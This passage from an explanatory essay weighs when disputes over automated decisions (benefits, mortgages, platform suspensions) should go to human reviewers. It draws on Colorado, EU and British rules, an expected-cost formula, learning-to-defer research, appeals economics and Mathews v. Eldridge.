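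CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, argued that attaching review rights to routine decisions would overwhelm operators and leave fewer resources for people with serious complaints. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months to comply. As one fallback, he proposed staggering the deadlines and starting with the most important duties, including human review. CCIA's point about volume is a good reason to exclude trivial decisions from the law, but it also supports giving serious ones priority.

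For now the right may be hard to enforce. According to Staney, only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, operators get 60 days to fix a violation, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

### Severe or irreversible harm

An operator can follow all these laws and still let software reject disputes that a person should review. An extra rule could exclude these disputes from automation, starting with those over essentials such as a home, an income or medical treatment, where a missed error does the most damage.

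The argument against the rule is that waiting also harms these same people most. If Ruth waits six weeks for a specialist when software could have restored her benefit the same day from new boarding records, the rule has hurt the person it was supposed to protect. Interim protection deals with much of this problem. Colorado's August draft would have required operators to suspend an adverse outcome during a human review where possible, and also while they corrected wrong data. The rule can avoid the rest of the problem by only preventing software from refusing, so that software could still restore a benefit like Ruth's without the wait.

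An operator shouldn't copy the draft's requirement that the harm be both severe and irreversible. Ruth's missing payments can be made later, but that won't undo an eviction for unpaid rent. The operator should consider what situation the person will be in after a normal wait if the decision is wrong. It should also set the rule by type of decision, so that every stopped disability benefit qualifies for specialist review and nobody has to prove hardship first. Some people with savings will get a specialist they could have managed without, but that is acceptable because it spares the others another form.

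### Judgment, credibility and facts the software can't use

Some rules deliberately leave room for judgment. For example, a rule may let an agency excuse a late form if the claimant had a good reason, without listing the good reasons, because whoever wrote it couldn't foresee them all. Software trained on past cases can estimate which reasons caseworkers usually accepted, but it is less reliable when a claimant gives a new one, which is the situation the discretion exists for.

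Consistency is a reasonable argument for using software even in these disputes. Two caseworkers may treat the same excuse differently, whereas software at least gives the same answer to the same facts. But an operator can get some of that consistency by showing specialists how colleagues decided similar cases, while leaving them free to depart from the pattern.

Disputes about credibility are harder. If a claimant says that she posted a form and the agency says that it never arrived, someone has to decide whether to believe her. A human reviewer can ask which post office she used, look for a receipt and notice if other forms went missing that week. These enquiries are the reason to use a person, since people are not good at spotting lies. The exclusion rule makes sense when such enquiries could settle the dispute.

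The case for excluding a dispute from automated review is clearest when the dispute depends on a fact the software can't take into account, as with the tenant cleared of her violations or the student with handwritten notes.

This class of disputes is shrinking because language models can now read a clinic letter or compare two drafts of an essay. An operator could reasonably lift the exclusion for a type of evidence once tests on past disputes show that the evidence changes the software's result when it should. These tests are needed because the software may store an uploaded letter without using it in the decision.

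### Discrimination and challenges to the system

If someone says that the software treats people of her age unfairly, having the same software decide again is a poor test because it will probably repeat the pattern she is complaining about. The counterarguments are that anyone can allege discrimination to skip the queue, and that human reviewers have prejudices too. A specialist who sees only one file may also be unable to tell whether age mattered.

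These are good reasons to give the reviewer better evidence, but not to let software reject the complaint. The operator can give the specialist the results for similar applicants of different ages and send the same figures to the policy team. If a few people make the allegation just to reach a human, the operator loses some staff time, but a strict test for allegations would turn away people who suspect discrimination and can't yet prove it.

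Colorado's ban on AI assistance needs careful reading in such cases, because running altered applications through the software is one of the best ways to detect discrimination. The August draft contained the same ban but also let a reviewer correct the software and repeat the decision, so the department evidently didn't mean to forbid every use of the original system.

A challenge to the system itself, such as a claim that a booking doesn't prove travel, should never end with an automated refusal, because the software applies the rule and can't judge whether the rule is sensible. But many people criticise the system in passing while disputing an ordinary mistake, and a policy team that had to review every such letter would have little time for other work. The operator can let software correct the mistake and pass the criticism on, as long as the person isn't told that the criticism has been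 rejected.

### Vulnerable people and repeated disputes

A person who is ill, in crisis or unable to read the operator's letters may not manage to explain what went wrong. A specialist can phone them to find out. But if the operator reserves this help for vulnerable people, it has to identify them. Asking for proof means collecting medical details that the operator doesn't otherwise need, and some people will refuse to describe themselves as vulnerable or won't realise that they are.

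A better rule would let anyone in a dispute that matters have a person review it on request, without giving a reason. Staff should also be able to move a case to a person when they notice someone struggling. Letters still have to be clear enough that people know they can ask, and the August draft in Colorado required operators to consider the reader's vulnerabilities when writing them. Some people who would have been fine with software will ask for a person too. If too many do, the operator can put people at risk of serious harm first in the queue.

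The last candidate is a dispute that continues after software has confirmed the decision once. Sending the person to a specialist at that point stops the operator from wearing her down with quick refusals. However, this rule favors persistent people, who don't always have the best cases. Applying it after one automated refusal instead of three reduces this problem, because fewer people will have given up by then. For the same reason, once a specialist has considered all her evidence, a further complaint with nothing new in it should go to an independent body, if one is available, and not back to the same office.

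### What if people are slower and less accurate?

Human review usually takes longer, as the British waits for benefit decisions show. It may also be less accurate. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing expert judgment with statistical prediction, mostly in medicine and psychology. The statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

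Those studies compared predictions across ordinary cases, but people who file disputes are a selected group. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 disputes, and 400 of the original decisions were wrong. Software that reruns the same data leaves all 400 errors. A specialist who is right 80% of the time corrects 320 of them and misses 80. She also wrongly reverses 120 of the 600 correct decisions, which leaves 200 errors in total.

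If only 100 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, the same specialist would correct 80 and miss 20, but she would also wrongly reverse 180 of the 900 correct decisions. There would again be 200 errors, twice as many as if she had done nothing. On these assumptions, human review reduces errors only if the share of wrong decisions among the disputes is larger than the specialist's own error rate.

The objection is therefore a good argument against sending every dispute to a person. It is a weaker argument against the exclusion rules above, because most of them pick out disputes where the software is likely to be wrong or can't use the relevant evidence. Wrong refusals can also do more harm than wrong payments. Ruth may lose her home if she is wrongly refused, whereas paying her for a few months when she wasn't entitled costs the agency money.

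An operator should still check the assumption with its own figures. If specialists reverse very few decisions in an excluded class, and an independent check of a sample finds that the original decisions were right, the class may be too broad. A low reversal rate alone doesn't prove this, because the specialists may be copying the software's decisions.

### Letting software grant a dispute but not refuse it

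Letting software decide only in the affected person's favour removes much of the conflict between speed and protection. The operator adds any new or corrected facts and reruns the decision. If the result gives the person everything she asked for, she gets it at once; otherwise, a specialist decides. Canada's visa triage works on the same principle.

The arrangement fits Colorado's Act quite well, because the Act gives people a right to human review after an adverse outcome. It fits the Digital Services Act less well, because Article 20(6) covers a platform's decisions on complaints in general, including decisions to grant them. On a literal reading, software can't grant a complaint unless qualified staff supervise.

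Granting an appeal can also harm someone else. Restoring a post that threatens a named woman helps its author at her expense, and giving a flat to one applicant denies it to another. Neither granting nor refusing is a safe default in such cases, so a person should make the decision either way.

Automated re-evaluation is also open to fraud. People who learn which correction triggers an automatic payment can submit a false one, and no reviewer is there to notice. The operator can cap the amount that software may grant, require a third-party record for larger sums, and have staff check a random sample. These controls will delay some honest people, but less than a full review would.

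Specialists who receive only the cases that automated re-evaluation did not grant may come to treat every file as a probable refusal. To guard against this, the operator can leave the result of the re-evaluation out of the file and tell specialists how often their colleagues reverse decisions in similar cases.

Software may grant only part of a claim, such as one month's arrears out of three. The operator should pay that month and treat the rest as undecided, because otherwise the partial grant would in effect refuse the other two months. The operator also needs a deadline for human review, since a dispute that is never decided is refused in practice. People with neat digital records will tend to get instant grants while people with handwritten notes wait, so the operator should compare waiting times between groups.

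### A checklist and four cases

An operator can turn these rules into six questions:

1. Does the law require a person to make this decision or review it?
2. If the decision is wrong, could the person suffer severe or irreversible harm before a normal review ends?
3. Does the answer depend on judgment, on credibility or on evidence that the software hasn't been shown to use properly?
4. Does she allege discrimination or challenge the system itself?
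5. Has software already refused this dispute once, or has she asked for a person?
6. Would granting the dispute harm somebody else?

If the answer to any of the first five questions is yes, software may grant the dispute but not refuse it, unless the law requires a person to decide grants too. If the answer to the sixth is yes, a person decides whether to grant or refuse the dispute.

If Ruth lived in Britain and nobody had looked at her case before the agency stopped her benefit payments, she could ask for a person to review it under Article 22C. Even if she didn't ask, her case would go to a person under the second, third and fourth questions, because she depends on the money, her evidence is a set of clinic letters, and she is disputing the use of bookings as proof of travel. The agency should pay her during the review. If boarding records arrive before the specialist opens the file, software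 can restore her benefit immediately.

Suppose Aisha applies for a mortgage in Colorado after January 1, 2027. The bank's software refuses her, and the bank reruns her application without the loan she has repaid. If the software approves her this time, she needs no further review. If it refuses her again, a specialist should take over quickly, because the seller may not wait 45 days and she could lose the house.

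Tomasz, an invented courier in the EU, delivers meals through an app. Its software decides that his identity photo doesn't match and suspends his account. If his country has already put the Platform Work Directive into law, a person should have made that decision in the first place, so reviewing it afterwards wouldn't fully correct the company's mistake. Tomasz also loses income every day he is suspended, but if someone else is using his account, restoring it automatically could put customers at risk. A person should compare the photos and decide the same day whether to restore the account.

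**A bicycle late fee.** Sam, also invented, disputes a $4 fee for returning a hired bicycle late. The laws above probably don't entitle him to human review of so small a charge, and the docking station's clock can probably settle the question. Software can check the record and reject his dispute. If he replies that the dock was broken and attaches a photograph, a person should answer him. That person can also check whether other riders had trouble at the same dock.

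## Weighing cost, delay and error to choose a path

The exclusion rules leave many disputes, like Sam's $4 bicycle fee, that software may refuse but a person could also decide. One way to choose between them is to estimate what each path would cost everyone involved, including the person who has to wait and may get the wrong answer:

expected cost = handling cost + (days × harm per day) + (probability of a wrong final outcome × loss if wrong)

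Handling cost is what the operator spends on the review. Harm per day is the harm each day of waiting does to the affected person, such as interest on money she borrows for rent. The last part is the damage a wrong outcome would do, multiplied by the chance that the outcome is still wrong when the review ends.

The formula is for comparing the three paths that decide a single case. An operator can add policy or regulator review to any of these paths, but can't replace them with either.

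### An invented example

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Path | Handling cost | Wait | Chance of a wrong outcome | Total if the loss is $200 and waiting costs $1 a day | Total if the loss is $10,000 and waiting costs $20 a day | Total if the loss is $20,000 and waiting costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated re-evaluation | $1 | 0 days | 15% | $31 | $1,501 | $3,001 |
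| Specialist review | $60 | 10 days | 6% | $82 | $860 | $1,260 |
| Independent review | $400 | 60 days | 3% | $466 | $1,900 | $1,000 |

For example, when the disputed loss is $10,000 and waiting costs $20 a day, specialist review costs $860 in total, made up of $60 for handling, $200 for waiting and $600 for expected error. Software is cheapest for the $200 dispute, even though it is wrong most often. Independent review is cheapest only in the last column, where the person has a lot to lose but waiting costs her little, perhaps because the operator keeps paying her in the meantime.

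Specialist review becomes cheaper overall than software when the loss, L, is large enough. If w is the harm per day of waiting, the two paths cost the same when 1 + 0.15L = 60 + 10w + 0.06L, which gives L = (59 + 10w) / 0.09. That is $767 when waiting costs $1 a day and $2,878 when it costs $20 a day. By the same calculation, independent review becomes cheaper overall than specialist review at $13,000 and $44,667 respectively.

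Nobody can estimate these losses precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough because the same review path remains the best choice across a wide range of losses. If delay costs $20 a day, an operator confident that a mistake would cost between $3,000 and $40,000 can choose specialist review without a more precise estimate.

### When specialists are short of time

The example assumes that a specialist is available within ten days for everyone who would benefit. Suppose instead that 300 disputes a week would be cheaper with a specialist, but the specialists can handle only 100. The operator should calculate how much specialist review would save on each dispute, 0.09L − 59 − 10w, and send the specialists the 100 disputes with the largest savings. If the smallest saving among those 100 is $450, sending any other dispute to a specialist would displace one that saves at least $450. This adds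 $450 to the effective cost of each specialist review, so with w at $20 a day, the loss at which specialist review becomes worthwhile rises from $2,878 to $7,878.

Economists call this extra $450 a shadow price. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that the best way to divide tasks between people and software with limited capacity is to give each task to the candidate with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a shadow price for their time. With two candidates, the scarcer one gets the tasks where their advantage is biggest. These aren't necessarily the hardest tasks, since a specialist doesn't improve accuracy on a dispute that she and the software would each get right half the time.

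Average accuracy can also mislead. Wu and colleagues compared two language models on a set of exam questions. One answered 47% correctly and the other 32%, but the weaker model was better at college chemistry. Their measure counts every mistake equally, so an operator would have to multiply the difference in accuracy by the loss a mistake would cause.

A weekly quota also leaves out the backlog. Suppose the specialists close ten disputes a day, and 200 more people will join the queue before it next empties. One extra dispute makes each of them wait a tenth of a day longer. If each day of waiting costs a person $20, the added delay costs them $400 in total, twice what the person who brought the extra dispute loses by waiting ten days.

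Backlogs can create more work, too. In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) studied the call centres that Missouri used to interview applicants for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Many rang back because they still needed food, and the queue grew again. About half of all denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview, and a judge ruled that the system violated applicants' right to due process. A standard staffing formula leaves out repeat calls from people who hung up, so it recommends too few staff. Daw and colleagues suggest combining a smaller number of new staff with other changes, such as shorter calls or less frequent renewals. A queue of disputes probably behaves similarly, because people who hear nothing write again and staff have more letters to read.

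A heavy workload can also change the error rate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as varying with the work already done, and sets upper and lower limits on that work. If overworked specialists in the invented example were wrong 12% of the time instead of 6%, specialist review would be worthwhile only for losses above $8,633, even without a shadow price.

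The most useful reviews may also take the longest. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals on an e-commerce platform. The 19 that succeeded needed an average of 4.89 investigative steps, compared with 2.00 for the other eight. The sample is small, but it makes sense that finding a mistake takes more work than confirming a decision. Holding every specialist to the average handling time may therefore discourage the work that finds errors.

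### Letting software pass cases to people

An operator can apply the formula to whole classes of disputes, or it can have software pass on individual cases that it is likely to get wrong. The simplest version is called selective prediction:

1. The software decides the dispute and produces a confidence score.
2. The operator uses cases with known answers to find out how often the software is right at each score.
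3. The operator sets a minimum score. The software's decision stands if it reaches the minimum, and otherwise a person decides.

A higher minimum leaves fewer errors among the software's decisions but gives people more work.

Learning to defer adds an estimate of how well the person would do. The software's low confidence doesn't justify referring a case to a specialist who would find it just as difficult. In the invented example, specialist review costs $259 more in handling and waiting when waiting costs $20 a day. If an error would lose $10,000, the review is worthwhile when the specialist is at least 2.6 percentage points less likely to be wrong than the software. If an error would lose $200 and waiting costs $1 a day, the difference must be at least 34.5 points.

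*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with a queue. Its costs closely resemble those in the formula here, covering the expert's time, each case waiting and each wrong answer. The paper proves that the system should pass a case to the expert only if the software's expected error costs more than the expert's time plus the delay to other cases. As the backlog grows, fewer cases meet that test. This is efficient, but two people with identical disputes can get different reviewers because one of them wrote in a busy week. An operator that finds this unfair can keep the same threshold all year and hire temporary staff for the peaks.

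They tested their method on mathematics and medical exam questions, using small language models from the Qwen family. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence score. On the medical questions, even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Treating the scores as the actual chance of being right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best method that learned from experts' answers. Current frontier models are much more capable, but they can still make the same mistake each time they answer a question.

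An operator that uses such a system learns whether the software was right only when a person checks. If the first few checks happen to go well, the operator may stop checking and never discover that the software is unreliable. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the worst about each confidence level until there is enough evidence to the contrary. They also assume that the experts are always right, which isn't true of people who review disputes, so an operator should have a second specialist check some of the reviewers' answers that it uses to judge the software.

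### Why confidence scores mislead on disputed cases

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions with 95% confidence, and the score is accurate, so 500 of them are wrong. People dispute 40% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones. The operator receives 200 disputes about wrong decisions and 190 about right ones. The software was wrong in 51% of the disputed cases, even though it made each of those decisions with 95% confidence.

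If e is the share of all decisions that are wrong, a is the chance that someone disputes a wrong decision, and b is the chance that someone disputes a right one, then the share of disputed decisions that are wrong is ea / (ea + (1 − e)b). The score measures 1 − e but not a or b, which depend on what people know and how hard it is to complain.

The operator therefore needs to measure the software's accuracy on past disputes. It should exclude the kinds that the exclusion rules now send to people, because the software may do better or worse on the rest. It should also send a random sample of the remaining disputes to specialists regardless of the software's confidence, since otherwise it will have no evidence about the cases where that confidence is highest.

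### What people know about their own cases

The gap between disputed and undisputed decisions is also the main economic argument for having appeals. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that people who lose a case know something about whether the decision was wrong, and that appeals let society use this knowledge at low cost because the higher tribunal hears only some cases. He argues that this is why the losing side starts an appeal, rather than the higher tribunal choosing which decisions to reopen.

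With the numbers above, having a specialist check all 10,000 decisions would cost $600,000, or $1,200 for each wrong decision. Checking only the 390 disputed decisions would cost $23,400, or $117 for each wrong decision among them, but it would miss the 300 wrong decisions that nobody disputed.

Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, asks whether society would do better to make the first decisions more accurate. For software, this will often be the better choice when many errors have the same cause, since one repair could prevent them all. Appeals work better for unusual facts that no first decision could reasonably take into account.

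He also criticised Shavell for assuming that appeal judges infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed, according to Shavell's (1996) *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*. In the example, a dispute raises the chance of an error from 5% to 51%, and an operator should use that evidence when deciding how thorough a review should be. But if reviewers reversed decisions merely because someone had disputed them, people with no case would have more reason to dispute decisions, and disputes would soon be very weak evidence of error.

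Appeals can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of reversal makes decision-makers more careful, and that this costs little if their decisions improve enough to prevent appeals. The threat doesn't affect software directly, so this works only if reversals have consequences the operator wants to avoid. Review could also make initial decisions worse, because an operator that expects reviewers to catch its mistakes may spend less on preventing them.

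### The Mathews v. Eldridge test

Courts have done a similar calculation without numbers. In 1972 a US agency stopped George Eldridge's disability benefit after concluding from medical reports that he had recovered. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, writing for the Supreme Court, set out three factors to consider:

- the private interest at stake
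- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

These factors correspond roughly to the loss and harm from waiting, the difference in error rates, and the handling cost. The second is especially useful because it depends on how much an extra safeguard would reduce errors. A high error rate doesn't justify a hearing if the hearing would repeat the same errors.

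Eldridge lost by six votes to two. Powell reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, and that doctors can explain a patient's condition in writing. He also held that the rules should reflect the usual risk of error rather than rare exceptions. His reasoning supports setting a routing rule for a whole class of disputes, though that rule may serve someone with an unusual case poorly.

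The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. The later part of the opinion, published by FindLaw, gives a reversal rate of 58.6% for appealed reconsiderations but only 3.3% overall. Neither figure is the error rate, because the first covers only people who persisted with an appeal and the second includes everyone who never challenged the agency. Claimants could also submit new evidence, so some reversals corrected decisions that had been reasonable at the time.

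The Court probably underestimated the harm of waiting. Eldridge would have waited more than a year for reconsideration and a hearing, and the Court expected other income or public assistance to support people like him in the meantime. But a footnote cites figures from 1965 showing that disabled workers' families had average savings of $4,862 and median savings of only $940. A few families with large savings had raised the average. An operator can make the same mistake if it estimates the harm of delay for an average customer.

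### Matching the procedure to the dispute

Lawyers have also tried to choose a procedure for each dispute at the start. *Remodeling the Multi-Door Courthouse to "Fit the Forum to the Folks"* (Hedeen, 2012) describes a dispute centre that the law professor Frank Sander proposed in 1976, with a screening clerk in Room 1 and services such as mediation, arbitration and an ombudsman in other rooms. The clerk would consider the nature of the dispute, the parties' relationship, the amount at stake, and the cost and speed of each process. The formula covers most of these factors but leaves out the relationship, which matters to someone like Tomasz, the courier, who may have to keep working for the app after the dispute.

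Sander and Goldberg (1994), in *Fitting the Forum to the Fuss*, turned the idea into a guide for lawyers. The lawyer first asks what the client wants, and then what is preventing a settlement. In two charts, Sander and Goldberg score each procedure on how well it meets those goals and overcomes those obstacles.

The settlement chart is of limited use for automated decisions about eligibility. Ruth either left the country or she didn't, and paying half the benefit would be wrong in both cases. But asking people what they want is still a good idea, because their answers help the operator estimate the harm of waiting. Someone who needs money by Friday may prefer a different path from someone who mainly wants her record corrected.

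Hedeen argues that screening should consider the people as well as the dispute, because illness or stress can prevent someone from taking part effectively. He would prepare people and adapt the process before ruling it out. The chance of a wrong outcome in the formula therefore depends partly on the person. A review that relies on written evidence may be right 94% of the time overall but much less often for people who struggle to write.

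*Renovating the Multi-Door Courthouse* (Edwards, 2013) argues that this kind of screening takes too much work in busy courts, happens too early and offers more options than people need. Edwards found that parties mostly stay with the process the court gives them. In Cobb County, Georgia, they used mediation 98% of the time despite having other options. The default path therefore deserves more of an operator's attention than the full list of choices, since most people will probably never leave it.

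### Bringing people in only on appeal

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose that software should make the first decision alone and that a person should get involved only if someone appeals. They write mainly about medicine but mean the idea to apply more widely. They give six reasons:

- Fewer cases need scarce experts.
- Appeals reveal facts that the software ought to consider.
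- People feel they have a voice.
- Human involvement in the first decision can make it worse.
- Reviewers can consider moral questions more carefully.
- Reviewers can correct errors and allow for rare circumstances.

For example, software that allocates kidneys may sensibly factor in how far an organ has to travel, but a reviewer might make an exception for a patient in Hawaii, who would otherwise wait unusually long.

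They would also vary how closely the reviewer examines the software's answer. If software is better than people at judging whether a spot on an X-ray needs attention, a person might step in only to correct a clear error. If someone says the model is unfair, the reviewer should start afresh.

The proposal's weakness is that many people never appeal. US insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment, including in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Out of 1,000 refusals, about 93 were changed on appeal and 885 went unchallenged. If a fifth of the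 unchallenged refusals were wrong, that would be 177 errors, nearly twice as many as appeals corrected.

Other data show lower success rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that 67% of appealed refusals were overturned in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the marketplace plans that people buy for themselves. Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, refused 19% of claims from in-network providers in 2024 (KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*). Members appealed fewer than 1% of refusals, and insurers upheld 66% of the refusals that were appealed (Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*). The insurers' trade group says that most refusals involve faulty or duplicate claims, or treatments that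 the plan doesn't cover. If so, the error rate among unappealed refusals could be low. These figures cover insurers' decisions in general, not only automated ones.

The people who appeal may not be the ones with the best cases. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines Cook County, Illinois, where a new algorithm was meant to make property tax assessments fairer. Owners of expensive homes appeal more often and win larger reductions, so appeals could partly or fully undo the algorithm's improvements.

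*School Choice with Appeals* (2026) tested two methods of assigning students to schools in an experiment. Appeals got students into schools about 0.3 places higher in their own rankings under one method, but made almost no difference under the other. Unfair assignments remained because some participants didn't appeal when they could have. An operator therefore has to judge its software together with the appeals that people actually bring.

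Cohen and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest free assistants to help people appeal. They also suggest fees, penalties for frivolous appeals and letting reviewers choose which cases to hear. A fee might deter weak appeals, but a $50 fee would be a much bigger obstacle for Ruth, whose payments have stopped, than for a landlord with ten flats. Free assistance is the better option if the operator wants people to decide whether to appeal based on the merits of their case.

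Their proposal works best when people can easily recognise an error and the loss is small. In other cases, the operator also needs to check decisions that nobody disputes. In the earlier example, 300 of the 9,610 undisputed decisions were wrong, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 16 errors and cost $30,000 to check. A specialist who is wrong 6% of the time would create more errors than she fixed if she changed decisions on her own, so a second specialist should confirm each change. The sample is useful mainly because it can reveal a common cause of the errors, which the operator can then fix for everyone.

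### Escalating in steps or assigning directly

An operator can start every dispute on the cheapest path and let people escalate, or send each dispute straight to the path with the lowest expected cost. With escalation, the expensive reviewers see only the escalated disputes, but whether this saves anything depends on how many people pursue their dispute after getting a wrong answer.

If 1,000 disputes each involve a $10,000 loss and $20 of daily harm, sending them all to specialists costs an average of $860 per dispute. Suppose software decides them first and wrongly refuses 150. If all 150 escalate, along with 50 people who were correctly refused, and specialists are still wrong 6% of the time, the average falls to $173. If only half of the 150 escalate, the average is about $859, so adding the software step saves almost nothing. If they escalate only as often as people appealed refusals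 in Medicare Advantage, the average is about $1,390. People who have already complained once may be more likely to escalate than that, but the remaining cases may also be harder for specialists to decide correctly.

Extra review steps can also add delay. Eldridge had to ask the same agency to reconsider before he could have a hearing, and British benefit claimants face a similar sequence. A first step that takes seconds does little harm if a refused case then goes to a human reviewer without the claimant filing another form. If the first step takes six weeks and rarely changes the decision, the operator should let people skip it.

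The problem with direct assignment is that the operator has to choose a reviewer when it knows least about the case. A procedure that Britain's benefits tribunal introduced during the pandemic offers a compromise. Judges began reading the papers first, and if a claimant was very likely to win, at least in part, the judge could issue a provisional decision without a hearing. Either side could reject that decision and have the hearing after all (JUSTICE and AJC's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*). This gave people with strong cases a quicker answer without taking away anyone's right to a hearing.

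An operator can have someone look briefly at each high-stakes dispute before choosing who reviews it. For low-stakes disputes, two minutes of a specialist's time may cost more than the occasional mistake, so following set steps makes more sense.

### Whose losses count?

The formula gives a different answer if the operator counts only its own costs. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the affected person $10,000 but costs the operator only $500, mainly in later complaints, and the operator loses nothing while that person waits. Automated re-evaluation then costs the operator $76 and specialist review $90, so it chooses automated re-evaluation. If it counted everyone's losses, automated re-evaluation would cost $1,501 and specialist review $860. A regulator that wants the operator to choose correctly has to make it bear more of the loss or require specialist review for such cases.

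The affected person may also pay for the review itself. Edwards estimated that each mediation in Cobb County cost the court $433 and the parties $1,858. A path can look cheap in the operator's budget because other people bear most of the cost, for example by taking a day off work to attend or paying a doctor for a letter.

The comparison should also include wrong grants. Powell pointed out that because welfare budgets are limited, money spent on protecting people who turn out to be ineligible may come from those who deserve help. An operator should estimate wrong refusals and wrong grants separately, since a specialist and software with the same overall error rate may differ in how often they make each mistake.

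Dollars are also a poor measure of harm when people have very different amounts of money. A $500 mistake may annoy one person and cause another to lose her home. If the operator ranks disputes by the amount at stake, the owner of an expensive house will come before a tenant disputing a small benefit payment. It would be fairer to base the estimated loss on what the money is for, with a high value for rent, food and medicine, and to use the same value for everyone whose dispute is in the same category.

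### What is hard to price

Some people want a human to hear them even if it won't change the outcome. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants and varied in features such as whether a person took part in the decision and whether rejected applicants could appeal.

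People were about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system in which a human decided with help from AI than one in which the AI decided alone. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% had about the same effect. The option to appeal added about 16 points. This figure hardly changed with the error rate, which suggests that people valued appeals for more than correcting mistakes.

Participants chose between descriptions, and real applicants might behave differently. The researchers also didn't tell participants how often appeals succeeded, so some may not have seen appeals as a way to correct errors. Still, the results are a reason not to treat better accuracy as a replacement for the right to appeal.

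An operator could add a dollar value for being heard to the formula, but people could then lose the right to a human reviewer whenever staff became expensive enough. A fixed rule is safer for something people are owed regardless of price, and the formula can then choose the cheapest path that respects the rule. The Supreme Court allowed for such a rule in *Mathews*, where Powell wrote that "financial cost alone is not a controlling weight", although he decided that Eldridge's hearing could wait.

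## Re-evaluation by software

How likely automated re-evaluation is to reach the wrong outcome depends mostly on what changes between the first decision and the second. "Automated re-evaluation" can refer to four procedures, which correct different errors.

| Procedure | Errors it can correct | Errors it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Same system, corrected data | A wrong, missing or outdated entry in a field the system uses | Correct data misread, facts with no field, a bad rule |
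| Same system, same data | A technical fault in the first run, or an unusual answer from a model whose answers vary | Almost everything else |
| Different model, same data | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Wrong data, and mistakes that both models make |
| Language model that reads the person's argument and evidence | Correct data misread, facts the first system left out | A bad rule, and false evidence that looks genuine |

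Rerunning the same system on corrected data is the safest kind of software re-evaluation, as long as the correction reaches every figure that depends on it. If Aisha's bank stored her debt-to-income ratio last month, the software may keep using that ratio after someone deletes the repaid loan from her record. The bank should also use the version of the model that refused her. A newer version might refuse her for an unrelated reason, and nobody could then tell whether the error had affected the first decision.

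Running the same system again on the same data usually helps only if something went wrong in the first run. For example, the connection to a credit agency might have dropped, and the software might have treated the missing report as a bad one.

Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text, are different because their answers to the same question can vary. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave 20 model set-ups the facts of 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. When they repeated a question without any arguments from the parties, each set-up gave its usual answer between 71% and 97% of the time. If a model rejects a particular dispute 90% of the time, someone who submits it three times has a 27% chance of winning at least once, whatever the merits of the case. The operator can avoid this by running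 the model several times itself and involving a person if the results differ.

### When the second system repeats the first one's errors

A different model corrects an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose 1,000 people dispute refusals, and 200 of the refusals are wrong. A model that repeats 20% of the errors leaves 40 wrong refusals, and one that repeats 70% leaves 140. If either model also reverses 5% of the 800 correct refusals, it creates 40 new errors, which brings the total to 80 for the first model and 180 for the second. The second model would add more errors than it corrects if it reversed more than 7.5% of the correct refusals.

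The software's grants also become less reliable as it repeats more of the original errors. When it repeats 20% of them, it grants 200 disputes, 40 of them wrongly. When it repeats 70%, it grants 100, also 40 of them wrongly. An operator that lets software grant disputes without a human check therefore needs to know how many errors the software repeats, even if specialists decide all the other disputes.

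A model's general accuracy is a poor guide to this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If they are wrong in shares p₁ and p₂ of cases, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong in this share of cases:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases, so the second repeats 5% of the first one's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong in 1.96% of cases, and the second repeats 39% of the first one's errors. The second model is still right 95% of the time overall, but people tend to dispute the decisions that the first model got wrong, where the second is most likely to be wrong too.

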